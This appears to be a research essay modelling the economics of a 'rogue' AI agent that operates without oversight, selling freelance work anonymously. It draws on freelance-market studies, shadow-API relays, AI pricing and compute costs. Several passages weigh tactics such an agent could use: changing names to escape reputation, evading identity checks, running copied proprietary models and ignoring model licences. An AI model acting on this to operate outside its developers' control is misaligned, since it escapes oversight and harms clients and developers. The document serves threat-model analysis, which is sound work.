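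| How far official prices exceed the cost of compute | $A$ | Developers keep their prices high |
| What the agent itself spends on a job | $k$ | It can run its own copy cheaply, with no training costs to recover |
| How much clients distrust the agent | $d$ | They don't ask who is doing the work, or a company lends the agent its name |
| How much work official products refuse | $A$ and $s$ no longer apply | There is plenty of it, and few others will do it |

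The argument that a rogue agent could still make a narrow or occasional profit depends on variation in these terms from job to job and from day to day, rather than on any one of them, because the agent can choose jobs where the terms are favourable.

In the shop owner's case, an agent that had no costs, even for running its model, would save only $3.50 a job, while using the official product takes $20 worth of her time. But the agent can charge for saving some of that time only if she would rather hire someone than do the job herself.

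## Whether clients buy from the developer or hire someone

When ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, it gave people who paid freelancers for short pieces of writing another way to get them. Economists have since used freelance platforms' records to see how many of these clients kept hiring. The records cover human freelancers, so they can show how much work is left for outside sellers but not how clients would treat a seller with no identity. The best evidence on that comes from people who already buy AI from strangers.

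### Freelance work since ChatGPT

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare people who wrote, edited or proofread with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. In this difference-in-differences design, anything that affects both groups equally, such as a weak economy, cancels out, and the remaining gap is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, the writers were getting 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earning 5.2 percent less, relative to the comparison group. The average freelancer in the sample made around $200 a month on the platform, so that loss is about $10 a month. The results for designers and artists were almost the same after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared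 in 2022.

The effect looks larger in job postings. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million postings from a large anonymous platform, dated January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 groups by the skills clients requested. With help from GPT-4o, they judged that ChatGPT could replace the freelancer in 12 groups, could assist the freelancer in 59 and made little difference in 45. Postings in the replaceable groups fell by 25 percent relative to the unaffected ones. Requests for "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent, real estate writing by 52 percent, and translation between Western European languages by 23 percent.

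But the actual number of replaceable postings fell by only 7 percent from before ChatGPT's release to September 2023. Most of the 25 percent gap arose because demand for other work grew. However, the models that clients could use instead of hiring someone in 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026.

The decline was mainly in jobs that clients expected to last less than three weeks. This may be because writing an advertisement and choosing between bidders takes about as long for one web page as for twenty, while doing the job oneself with ChatGPT takes much less time for one page than for twenty. Clients therefore stop hiring for small jobs first. A rogue agent would probably want to start with these jobs, because clients have the least to lose on them from trying an unknown seller.

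Other studies of the same period broadly agree about writing. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites Demirci and colleagues, who found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive work within eight months, and that posts for image creation fell by 17 percent once image generators arrived. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found fewer jobs and fewer clients for text and coding on Upwork, but no such effect for images. The fall in clients suggests that some people stopped hiring for this work altogether.

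None of these studies can show where the missing clients went. They may have used ChatGPT, dropped the project, or hired one freelancer who now does the work of three. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with strong past performance lost at least as much as the rest, and possibly more. We would expect this if clients had left to do the work themselves, since a freelancer's reviews don't matter to somebody who isn't hiring. But it could also have happened because ChatGPT helped weaker freelancers catch up with the best ones. That would be better for a rogue agent, because it would mean that clients were becoming more willing to hire people without a record.

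Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work at either OpenAI or Upwork, used data from both companies in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. They sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the conversations but about 1.3 percent of Upwork's job posts. Over the two years to the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Posts for video and animation, which people use ChatGPT for less, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

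Of the 63 categories that Chin and colleagues compared, 43 fit this pattern, either losing share on Upwork when people used ChatGPT heavily for them or gaining share when people didn't. The other 20 did the opposite. Web development, for example, lost almost two percentage points of Upwork's posts in the year to the first half of 2026, though it accounted for less than half a percent of the ChatGPT conversations. Perhaps people who build websites with AI prefer coding agents to a chat window.

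The comparison can't follow individuals, so nobody knows whether the people asking ChatGPT for blog posts used to pay freelancers for them. Both OpenAI and Upwork also gain if customers believe that AI products and freelancers serve different needs. Still, the fall in content writing is unflattering for Upwork, and it agrees with the independent studies.

### Fewer clients and larger jobs

Upwork's more recent financial figures come from the company itself for the third quarter of 2025 and from PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* for the second quarter of 2026.

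| | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active clients | 794,000 | 763,000 |
| Yearly spending per active client | $5,036 | $5,230 |
| Clients multiplied by spending | $4.00 billion | $3.99 billion |
| Total spending in the quarter, against a year earlier | up 2% | down 3.6% |

In nine months Upwork lost 31,000 clients, but the remaining clients spent enough to keep total yearly spending almost unchanged. Quarterly spending, which shows changes sooner, had started to fall.

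Upwork had estimated that AI was likely to automate about 10 percent of the work on its platform, by value. In 2026 its chief executive, Hayden Brown, told analysts that this part was shrinking faster than the company had expected. If it were still a tenth of the total, clients would be spending about $97 million a quarter on it. That is very little compared with an AI developer's sales, but the agent in the earlier example, which did 100 jobs a day at $1.67 above cost, made a profit of only about $61,000 a year. The market could shrink for years and still have room for a few agents of that size, if they can win the work from other sellers.

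Demand is growing for larger projects that use AI. Chin and colleagues counted a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills or tools, or for help improving AI output. Fixed budgets for these posts were about 52 percent higher than for other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, but clients who hired by the hour bought 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. So clients pay more for AI-related projects mainly because the projects are bigger. Typical examples are adding a chatbot to a company's existing software, or editing AI-generated clips into a finished video. Earlier Upwork research that Chin and colleagues cite found that smaller jobs, in which a freelancer simply runs an AI tool, were becoming more common but less lucrative.

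An agent can save a client more time on a big project, but big projects usually require more trust too. Suppose the shop owner wants a chatbot that can look up her customers' orders. With an official product, she would pay $30 in fees and spend ten hours of her own time, which she values at $400. Managing an agent would take her three hours, or $120, so if she fully trusted the agent, she would pay up to $310. But the chatbot needs access to her customers' names and addresses, and a leak would cost her $3,000. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the agent will misuse the data, she will pay $150 less, or at most $160. If a leak would cost her $6,000, she will pay at most $10.

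If the shop owner puts the risk of a leak by a verified freelancer at 1 percent, and a leak would cost her $3,000, he can charge $120 more than the agent, compared with $4 more on the small program. The growing part of the freelance market therefore isn't obviously a good place for a rogue agent, even if the agent does excellent work.

### Firms that have not bought AI

Clients who have never used an official product may not realise that they could do the work themselves with one, and many firms still don't use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a US Census survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up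 from 27 percent a year earlier.

These numbers overstate the opportunity for an outside seller. A plumbing company that doesn't use AI may have no reason to hire a programmer online either. Firms that hire remote freelancers are probably quicker than average to try new software, and an employee may use a personal subscription at work without the firm counting it. On the other hand, a firm that has bought AI for customer service may still hire somebody to make a video. The survey roughly shows how far official products have spread, but the remaining 78 percent of firms can't all be counted as potential customers.

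### AI can help with hiring too

A client choosing between using an official product and hiring a seller faces a small version of what economists call the make-or-buy decision. In 1937, Ronald Coase argued that firms do some work themselves because buying from outsiders requires them to find a supplier, agree on terms and check the result. When these transaction costs fall, it makes sense to buy more. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents can do much of this searching, negotiating and checking cheaply. They name freelance hiring as one of the markets where agents could help, because there are more candidates than a person has time to consider.

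The shop owner would pay up to $8 for the program that sorts her orders, partly because hiring the agent would take $10 worth of her time. Suppose an AI assistant writes the advertisement, reads the bids and tests the finished program, so that hiring takes only $2 worth of her time. She will now pay up to $16. The agent's cost is still $3.50, so its largest possible profit rises from $4.50 to $12.50.

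But an assistant that can write a clear description of the program and test whether it works can probably also get an official product to write it. If that cuts the cost of her own effort from $20 to $4, the most she would pay the agent is zero, and the agent loses the sale. Shahidi and colleagues give a "bespoke script" as an example of something an AI agent could write and revise for its owner.

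Better assistants therefore benefit outside sellers only if they offer work that the assistants can't do. A designer with unusual taste or a lawyer who can sign a document may benefit. A rogue agent that runs a model similar to the client's assistant has less to gain, because the same jobs will usually be easy or hard for both.

Shahidi and colleagues also note that, with applications now easy to produce, some employers already receive several times as many as they used to, which makes it harder to choose the right person. They expect platforms to respond to large volumes of AI-written material with fees, limits and proof of identity. An established freelancer can deal with these more easily than an agent that has no identity documents.

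The history of online shopping is a good reason to doubt that AI assistants will make this market fiercely competitive. Prices for similar goods stayed far apart online, although many economists had expected something close to Bertrand competition because customers could compare prices in seconds. Sellers responded by making their products harder to compare and obscuring what they really charged. Shahidi and colleagues think the same could happen when AI agents do the shopping. If it does, some clients will keep overpaying, and a rogue agent might be among the sellers who benefit.

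### What a new name costs

So far the anonymity discount has been an invented $5. Economists have two standard explanations for why such a discount exists.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes how good sellers can leave a market when buyers can't judge quality, using the example of used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. Suppose a good program is worth $40 to a shop owner and a bad one is worth nothing. If half of the sellers are honest and she can't tell which, she should pay at most $20. An honest programmer who needs $25 for his time then leaves the market, which lowers the share of honest sellers and the price she is willing to pay, and in the worst case only the bad sellers remain.

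This spiral is less dangerous for an honest AI agent than for an honest person, because the agent can survive on much less money. With a cost of $3.50, it could stay in business as long as at least one seller in eleven was honest. However, a cheat that delivers a broken program spends even less.

Reviews are the usual remedy because they let an honest seller stand out, but a seller can escape a bad review by opening a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) concludes that newcomers have to "pay their dues". Suppose a cheat can take a $20 deposit and immediately return under another name. If clients pay newcomers as much as established sellers, the cheat loses nothing by switching names. If newcomers have to accept $2 less on each of their first ten jobs, giving up an established name costs $20, which cancels the gain from stealing the deposit.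 Honest newcomers have to accept the lower pay too, because clients can't tell them apart from returning cheats.

A rogue agent that kept one name would finish this period after ten jobs. But if it changed its name every ten jobs to avoid being traced, it would lose $2 on every job. Friedman and Resnick suggest charging for new names, or giving each person one name that can't be replaced. Shahidi and colleagues describe a recent version of the second idea, in which the World Foundation scans users' irises to confirm that each user is a different human. An agent couldn't pass such a test without a person's help, and that person would probably want a share of the income.

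The size of the discount is harder to establish. In an experiment by Resnick and colleagues, an established eBay dealer sold matching batches of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more under his usual name (*The Value of Reputation on eBay*, 2006). On a $40 program, that would be about $3. The discount may be larger for programming, because a programmer with a client's password can do much more damage than a postcard seller, who can lose the buyer only the price of the postcards.

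On freelance platforms, newcomers may find it harder to get hired at all than to get a decent price. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), the economist Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen workers on oDesk, which later became part of Upwork, and left public evaluations of their work. These workers did substantially better in the following months than similar applicants she hadn't hired. If a single job and review help that much, an agent might escape most of the discount fairly quickly. It would still need someone to give it a first job, and it would have to keep its account.

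### People who already buy AI from strangers

Some people already pay unidentified sellers for AI through relays, services that pass a customer's requests to a model and return the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for relays that offer well-known models in places where the developer doesn't sell them, and that don't explain where their access comes from. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs the study found, and four of the 17 had closed before the paper was finished.

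Their customers included AI researchers, who should know the risks better than most. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers from two major conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They eventually traced the 17 services to 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access. People also turned to these services because of high prices and payment problems.

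So an anonymous seller doesn't always have to offer a large discount. If a customer can't buy the official product, its price doesn't limit what she will pay. The same is true if the official product refuses the work she wants done. She also risks little by trying a relay, because she can deposit a few dollars and leave if the answers are bad.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) that relays also attract customers by charging less, accepting more convenient payments and offering many models through one account. They tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and ten charged at least as much as the official API. Relays that charge full price presumably have some customers who prefer them to the developer for reasons other than cost, but the researchers had no sales figures, so the number is unknown. They also studied only relays that took credit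 cards or PayPal. A rogue agent that accepts only cryptocurrency would need customers who are more willing to take risks.

Customers of these services have good reason to doubt that they are getting the model advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services, using a fingerprint test that compares a model's answers to a set of questions with the answers known models give. Of the 24 models, 11 failed, meaning that their answers looked more like those of a different model. When the researchers tried the test on services they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged an honest one only 3 percent of the time.

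Some of those results may still be misleading. On two services, the model offered as GPT-5 had a fingerprint matching GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. GLM-4-9B could hardly have done that well, so the fingerprint test may have correctly detected a difference from GPT-5 but misidentified the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test on all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent through Google's own API. The services may have been running the right model with its reasoning turned down to save money.

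Wu and colleagues compared the relays' answers with answers from the official APIs on the same day. The answers differed significantly for seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so it only suggests that paying more gets a customer better service. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and quality, but their sample was also small.

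A difference in the answers doesn't prove that a relay swapped the model, since hidden instructions or different settings could also change the answers. The comparison can also miss swaps. In a simulation where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, supplied a quarter of the answers meant to come from Astra, the test detected the swaps only 4 percent of the time. When Wu and colleagues retested the relays 11 to 18 days later, six again showed differences, three no longer did, and two that had shown none before now did.

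Five relays also reported processing thousands more tokens than the official API did for identical requests. In one case, the official API counted 36 tokens and two relays counted 4,416. At another relay, the researchers could check their account balance and confirmed that they were charged for the extra tokens. An ordinary customer would struggle to notice this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a buyer usually sees only the returned text and has no access to the model or the machines that run it.

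A client who buys finished work is in a better position. The shop owner doesn't care which model wrote her program if it sorts her orders correctly. She can check that in a minute, but she can't easily check whether the program also sends her customers' addresses to somebody else. A rogue agent should therefore lose the least business to distrust on work that the client can judge completely by looking at it, such as a poster or a product description. But official products already do this kind of work well, and the freelance studies found some of the steepest declines in short pieces of writing.

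### Who is still hiring, and for how long

Clients are most likely to buy from the developer when they need something short that they can describe in a few sentences and judge for themselves. Many of these clients have already left the freelance platforms. Clients who still hire someone tend to want larger projects, which usually require more trust. A rogue agent therefore has better prospects with people who haven't got round to using AI products or who can't buy them.

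The first group is shrinking, but slowly. Upwork's active clients fell by 4 percent in a year. If the share of US firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it wouldn't reach 50 percent until 2031. It could easily get there sooner, since new technologies often spread faster once they are familiar, and official products keep getting easier to use. Upwork found that the work AI can do most easily is disappearing faster than the overall figures indicate. An agent that relied on clients not knowing about official products might have several years of customers, but it would have to find them among many people who don't need its services and bid against lawful freelancers who use the same models.

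The size of the second group depends more on developers' and governments' rules than on how good the products are. It could shrink suddenly if a developer began selling in a new country or accepting another form of payment, or grow if a government imposed new restrictions. These customers already buy from strangers. But most of the sellers they use resell access to somebody else's model, so a rogue agent would compete with dozens of other anonymous businesses that already have customers and may be willing to cheat.

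## How close AI prices come to the cost of compute

If competition pushes official prices down to the cost of compute, a rogue agent can't undercut them by much. AI prices have fallen a long way, but a price can fall either because sellers accept thinner margins or because the work has become cheaper to do. Only thinner margins bring the price closer to cost, so falling prices alone don't prove that competition is pushing them toward cost.

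### Per token, per level of capability and per job

The size of a price drop also depends on which price is measured. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens to write the shop owner's program, so the program costs her $1. A year later, the developer still charges $10 for that model, but an equally capable new model costs $2 per million tokens. The new model reasons at length before answering and uses 400,000 tokens, so the program costs 80 cents. The price per token of equally capable models has fallen by 80 percent, but the price of the finished program has fallen by only 20 percent. A rogue agent sells finished programs, so the 20 percent drop is the one that matters to it.

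The steepest price declines are in the price per token at a fixed capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, took milestones on six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and looked for the cheapest model that could match each one at each date. One milestone was GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023, the cheapest model that could match it was GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher and cost 12 cents per million tokens.

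Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, covers the whole market instead of following the cheapest model. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, matched the results to 21,024 list prices, and fitted the equation

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here $p_{et}$ is the price per token of listing $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is the model's capability, and $\beta$ measures how much more a seller charges for a more capable model. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall price level, $\delta_t$ tracks how prices change from month to month for a model of the same capability, and $\varepsilon_{et}$ is the error. Zhu also followed the prices of individual listings over time. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) grouped models by market tier and estimated how long prices in each tier take to halve.

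In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the price of a finished job. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the lowest price any host charged per token, so a model with cheap tokens could still be expensive if it reasoned at length. A September 2026 estimate from Epoch AI also covers whole tasks, and uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches a given level of performance.

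| Source | What it prices | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Tokens from the same listing | January 2025 to July 2026 | down 7% |
| Du | Tokens from models in the same tier | 2020 to 2026 | down 47% (economy) or 36% (mid-tier) |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, market-wide | January 2025 to July 2026 | down about 40% |
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a set score | 2021 to February 2025 | divided by 9 to 900 |
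| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | divided by 5 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Tasks at a fixed level of performance | since 2023 | divided by 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run with the best models of the day | April 2024 to November 2025 | multiplied by 3 to 18 |

Zhu's 40 percent has a wide 95 percent interval, from 10 to 59 percent. The whole fall happened in 2025, in a few steps when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano went on sale, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. When Zhu followed only the cheapest listing above a fixed capability, its price fell by 37 or 57 percent a year, depending on how capable the model had to be. Both rates are much slower than the slowest fall Epoch AI found. Zhu's data and Epoch AI's barely overlap in time, so the difference may be because prices were falling faster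 before 2025. Epoch AI warned that its steepest falls might not last.

The price of a completed task is harder to estimate. Zhu withdrew a result about it that appeared in the paper's first version, because the only available counts of tokens per task came from July or August 2026. Applying them to earlier months assumes that each model always used the same number of tokens, and even under that assumption the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. This doesn't refute Epoch AI's estimate, since Zhu had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models used in it.

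The official fee has very probably been falling quickly for simple jobs, but it may well have been rising for jobs that need the best model available. Neither trend determines how much a rogue agent can keep. If the price of making the shop owner's program with an official product falls from $3 to 30 cents, and the agent's cost falls by the same $2.70, the agent's margin doesn't change.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate falling costs from stronger competition as causes of the decline in AI prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so they assumed that its price stays close to the cost of the GPUs and treated any drop in price as a drop in cost. Prices for closed models, which only the developer and its partners can sell, fell only slightly faster. They attribute the largest part of the decline, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms, and smaller parts to hardware and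 competition. Anthropic's recent price cuts fit this pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports the company's statement that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, and that it achieved this "while preserving our margins".

### One model, many hosts

The assumption about open-weight models can be checked because many companies sell exactly the same ones. If Bertrand competition works anywhere in this market, it should work there. For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily compare hosts and switch between them. OpenRouter grew from 27 hosts in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and by then at least ten hosts offered each of 14 open-weight models.

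The hosts' prices did not converge. Demirer and colleagues measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the prices divided by their average. For some models it reached 1.7, about what it would be if nine hosts charged $1 and a tenth charged $15. Faster hosts tended to charge more, but differences in quality explained only part of the spread.

Of course, a host that asks for $15 may have hardly any customers. It is more telling that cheaper hosts didn't take the whole market. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cut its price by 1 percent, it sold only slightly more than 1 percent more tokens. Economists call this ratio the price elasticity of demand, $\epsilon$, and a seller with a constant elasticity above 1 and a cost of $c$ makes the most profit at a price of

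$$p = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon - 1}\,c$$

A developer's most profitable price is 11 percent above cost if the elasticity of demand for its product is 10, and six times cost if the elasticity is 1.2. In Bertrand's model the elasticity is infinite, so the price equals cost.

The estimate doesn't establish that hosts charge six times their costs. It comes from day-to-day price changes, so it would barely capture a business that takes a month to change hosts. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully rule out demand affecting prices rather than prices affecting demand. Some hosts also give away access to popular models, presumably at a loss. Still, ninety hosts selling largely the same models haven't settled on one price, so competition for a rogue agent's customers is unlikely to be perfect either.

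On OpenRouter, open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet they supplied only 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45 percent in August. Either the benchmarks don't measure something that customers care about, or customers will pay a lot for a familiar name.

### What developers keep

The best evidence about a developer's costs is the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In the first half of that year, Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. It therefore kept about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, and its prices averaged nearly seven times those costs. (It kept 66 cents after also paying for marketing and the cut cloud companies take for reselling Claude.) Tom's Hardware calculated the 85 cents from Anthropic's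 own figures for revenue and costs. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but don't require an audit of half-year figures. But Anthropic would face lawsuits from investors if the figures were false.

OpenAI has filed for a listing confidentially, so it has published nothing comparable. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was keeping about 70 percent of its revenue after the cost of running models for paying customers, up from 52 percent at the end of 2024. That figure is unaudited.

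Anthropic's margin has risen, whereas Bertrand's model would predict a fall. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* relays a report that the company's gross margin was minus 94 percent in 2024, which means it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it took in. The margin was 12 percent in the first half of 2025 and 85 percent a year later. Anthropic's prices went from below the cost of serving customers to far above it while many new competitors arrived.

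The prices of open-weight models offer a rough check on this. If hosts charge about 13 percent of the price of a closed model of similar ability, and their prices are near cost, then closed models sell for seven or eight times the cost of serving them. That is close to Anthropic's ratio for 2026. But the agreement could be partly luck, because the host prices are from 2025, when Anthropic's margin was much lower, and an open-weight model may be cheaper to run than a closed one with the same score.

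At Anthropic's ratio, about 44 cents of the shop owner's $3 fee would go to serving costs, so the earlier example's $1 of compute was probably too high for a product like Claude. A seller that could run an equally good model at the same cost could earn up to $2.56 a job above its serving costs, even if it saved her no time.

Competition may still be limiting what developers earn overall, because they spend most of the difference between their prices and their serving costs trying to stay ahead. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts the company's total compute and infrastructure bill at 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of that went on training, research and internal use, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million. It has since become modestly profitable, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the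 third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* in the newsletter thezvi. A developer whose prices covered only its serving costs couldn't pay for its next model, and would soon lose its customers to one that could. Official prices can therefore stay well above the cost of compute even when no developer makes much profit.

### Heavy users pay less

These ratios are averages, and some subscribers pay far less than API prices. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and each job would cost $3 at API prices and costs the developer 44 cents to serve. A customer who does five jobs a month costs the developer $2.20. One who does 60 costs it $26.40 and pays 33 cents a job, which is less than the developer spends. If there are nine light users for every heavy one, the developer collects $200 from the ten of them and spends $46.20.

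When Anthropic announced weekly limits in 2025, it said that one subscriber had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its model on a $200 plan.

A rogue agent is least likely to win work from heavy users. They have the most jobs to offer, but they probably also have subscriptions, so the developer's 85 percent margin doesn't help the agent sell to them.

Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* takes the uniform price per token that developers charge API customers as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. That was easier to believe when Anthropic was losing money on every customer. But if developers start competing on price, they have plenty of room to cut.

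### Why competition hasn't closed the gap

Bertrand's model assumes that sellers can serve every customer, which AI developers can't do. According to its prospectus, Anthropic has always operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute", and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In 1983, the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman found that, under fairly general conditions, sellers who choose their capacity first and then compete on price reach the same result as in Cournot's model, where the price stays above cost.

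Suppose clients would take 100 jobs a day at a price of zero, and 10 fewer for each dollar added to the price. Two hosts each pay $1 in advance for the chips to do one job a day, and running the chips costs almost nothing. If each installs enough for 30 jobs, they can do 60 jobs together, and clients want that many at $4 each. Neither host gains by charging $3.90, because its chips are fully used and it would lose 10 cents a job. If one host expanded to 40 jobs, the price would have to fall to $3 to fill them, and its daily profit would drop from $90 to $80. Both therefore stop at 30 and keep $3 on each job, even though they compete on price every day.

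With 20 hosts instead of two, the price would be about $1.43. Capacity limits therefore better explain a large gap between price and cost among a few developers than among many open-weight hosts, unless chips are so scarce that nobody can get enough.

Computing capacity may not stay scarce. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of additional capacity, and Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink if the hardware arrives before the customers do. In a glut, the price of renting chips could fall steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner wrote off the $38 billion over five years, operating costs would be only about a tenth of the yearly total. Owners with spare chips would do better to rent them out at any price above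 operating costs than to leave them idle.

Customers also don't regard developers' products as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found that different models led in different kinds of work, and that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly took customers from older versions of Sonnet rather than from other companies. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, Fradkin (2025) concluded that such differences leave developers some power over their prices.

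More than half of the companies in Demirer and colleagues' data used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90 percent of their work with one. This may be because changing models means rewriting instructions and testing everything again. But switching can't be very hard, since none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. Customers seem much more willing to switch to a better model than to a cheaper one.

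Developers behave as if they know this. Anthropic kept the price nearly the same when it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the better Claude 4 Sonnet. In Zhu's data, the average list price rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026, and the fall in the price of capability came entirely from better models.

Some loyal customers pay $3 for a closed model when a host would sell them something similar for 40 cents. Their loyalty raises the most a rogue agent could charge, but customers who won't try a cheaper model from a lawful host are unlikely to go looking for an anonymous seller.

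### Who gains when chips are scarce

Scarce chips keep official prices up, but they also raise costs for a rogue agent that rents chips, because it is bidding for the same ones. In the earlier example, an agent with its own copy of a model spent $1.50 on the shop owner's program and could keep $6.50 of the $8 she would pay. Suppose that $1 of that cost is chip rental and that rents triple. The program now costs the agent $3.50, and the agent's margin falls to $4.50, the same as it would make by buying tokens at the official price. If the developer also raises its fee by $2, the agent can charge up to $10 and its margin returns to $6.50, no higher than before the rents rose.

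If compute rents rise, the developer may well leave its fee unchanged. The prices of closed models rarely change after launch, and a developer that signed its compute contracts a year ago still pays last year's rates. An agent renting by the hour would pay the current, higher rate while competing with the developer's fixed fee. This could last for months, and the agent couldn't easily protect itself by signing a long contract of its own.

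The extra money goes to whoever owns the chips, as in the model by Ide and Talamàs, or to whoever rented them before the price rose. In the real market, unlike in the model, cloud companies and developers share the gain through long contracts and investments in each other. For example, Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. A rogue agent renting a few GPUs under a false name would get no share of the gain through these arrangements.

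It therefore matters why an official price is above the cost of compute. If a developer charges extra to pay for research, or because customers like its brand, an agent running its own copy of a comparable model could charge less and still make money. If the price is high because chips are scarce, the agent's costs are high for the same reason. Anthropic's 85 percent probably reflects both, though its accounts don't show how much comes from each. The accounts do show that its serving costs are low at the rates it pays for compute, so scarcity hasn't yet raised those rates close to the value of the work.

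That could change as models improve. In an essay summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that compute is cheap compared with human labor partly because AI can't yet do much of what the best people do. When it can, he expects companies to bid up the price of chips, perhaps tenfold or more, pricing out uses such as short joke videos. He thinks this will last until robots can build chips and data centers cheaply. A rogue agent that relies on small jobs would struggle to pay for its compute well before then. If an hour on a chip produces $50 worth of engineering, companies could bid its price well above the $5 an agent would earn by using it to make a poster.

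## Whether a rogue agent's costs are lower than a developer's

High chip rents raise every seller's costs, but two sellers that pay the same rent can still have very different costs per token. A rogue agent's cost per token depends on whether it buys tokens or produces its own. If it produces its own, the cost also depends on how much work it can find for the chips.

### Where the agent gets its model

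The easiest option is to pay for an official API. The agent then pays the same retail price for its main input, AI tokens, that its clients could pay. In the shop owner's case, the agent spends $3.50 on her program, $3 of it on tokens. A developer with Anthropic's ratio of price to serving cost would spend about 44 cents on the same tokens. The agent can use the discounts that developers offer everyone, but so can lawful freelancers. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) mentions about half off for work that can wait and repeated input at roughly a tenth of the usual price.

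If the agent uses an open-weight model, it competes with professional hosts that sell the same model and with developers whose closed models are stronger. It might save a little by ignoring the model's licence. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, notes that Kimi K3's licence has a clause on selling the model as a service, which lawful hosts have to follow.

A copied proprietary model would match the official product only until the developer's next release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so a copy of either of the first two would have matched Anthropic's latest Opus for about ten weeks. The release of Opus 4.6 would have hurt the agent more than that of Opus 4.7. On the Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, Opus 4.6 scored more than 5 points above its predecessor and Opus 4.7 less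 than 1 point above. Other developers can also overtake a copy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks after Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on the index, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

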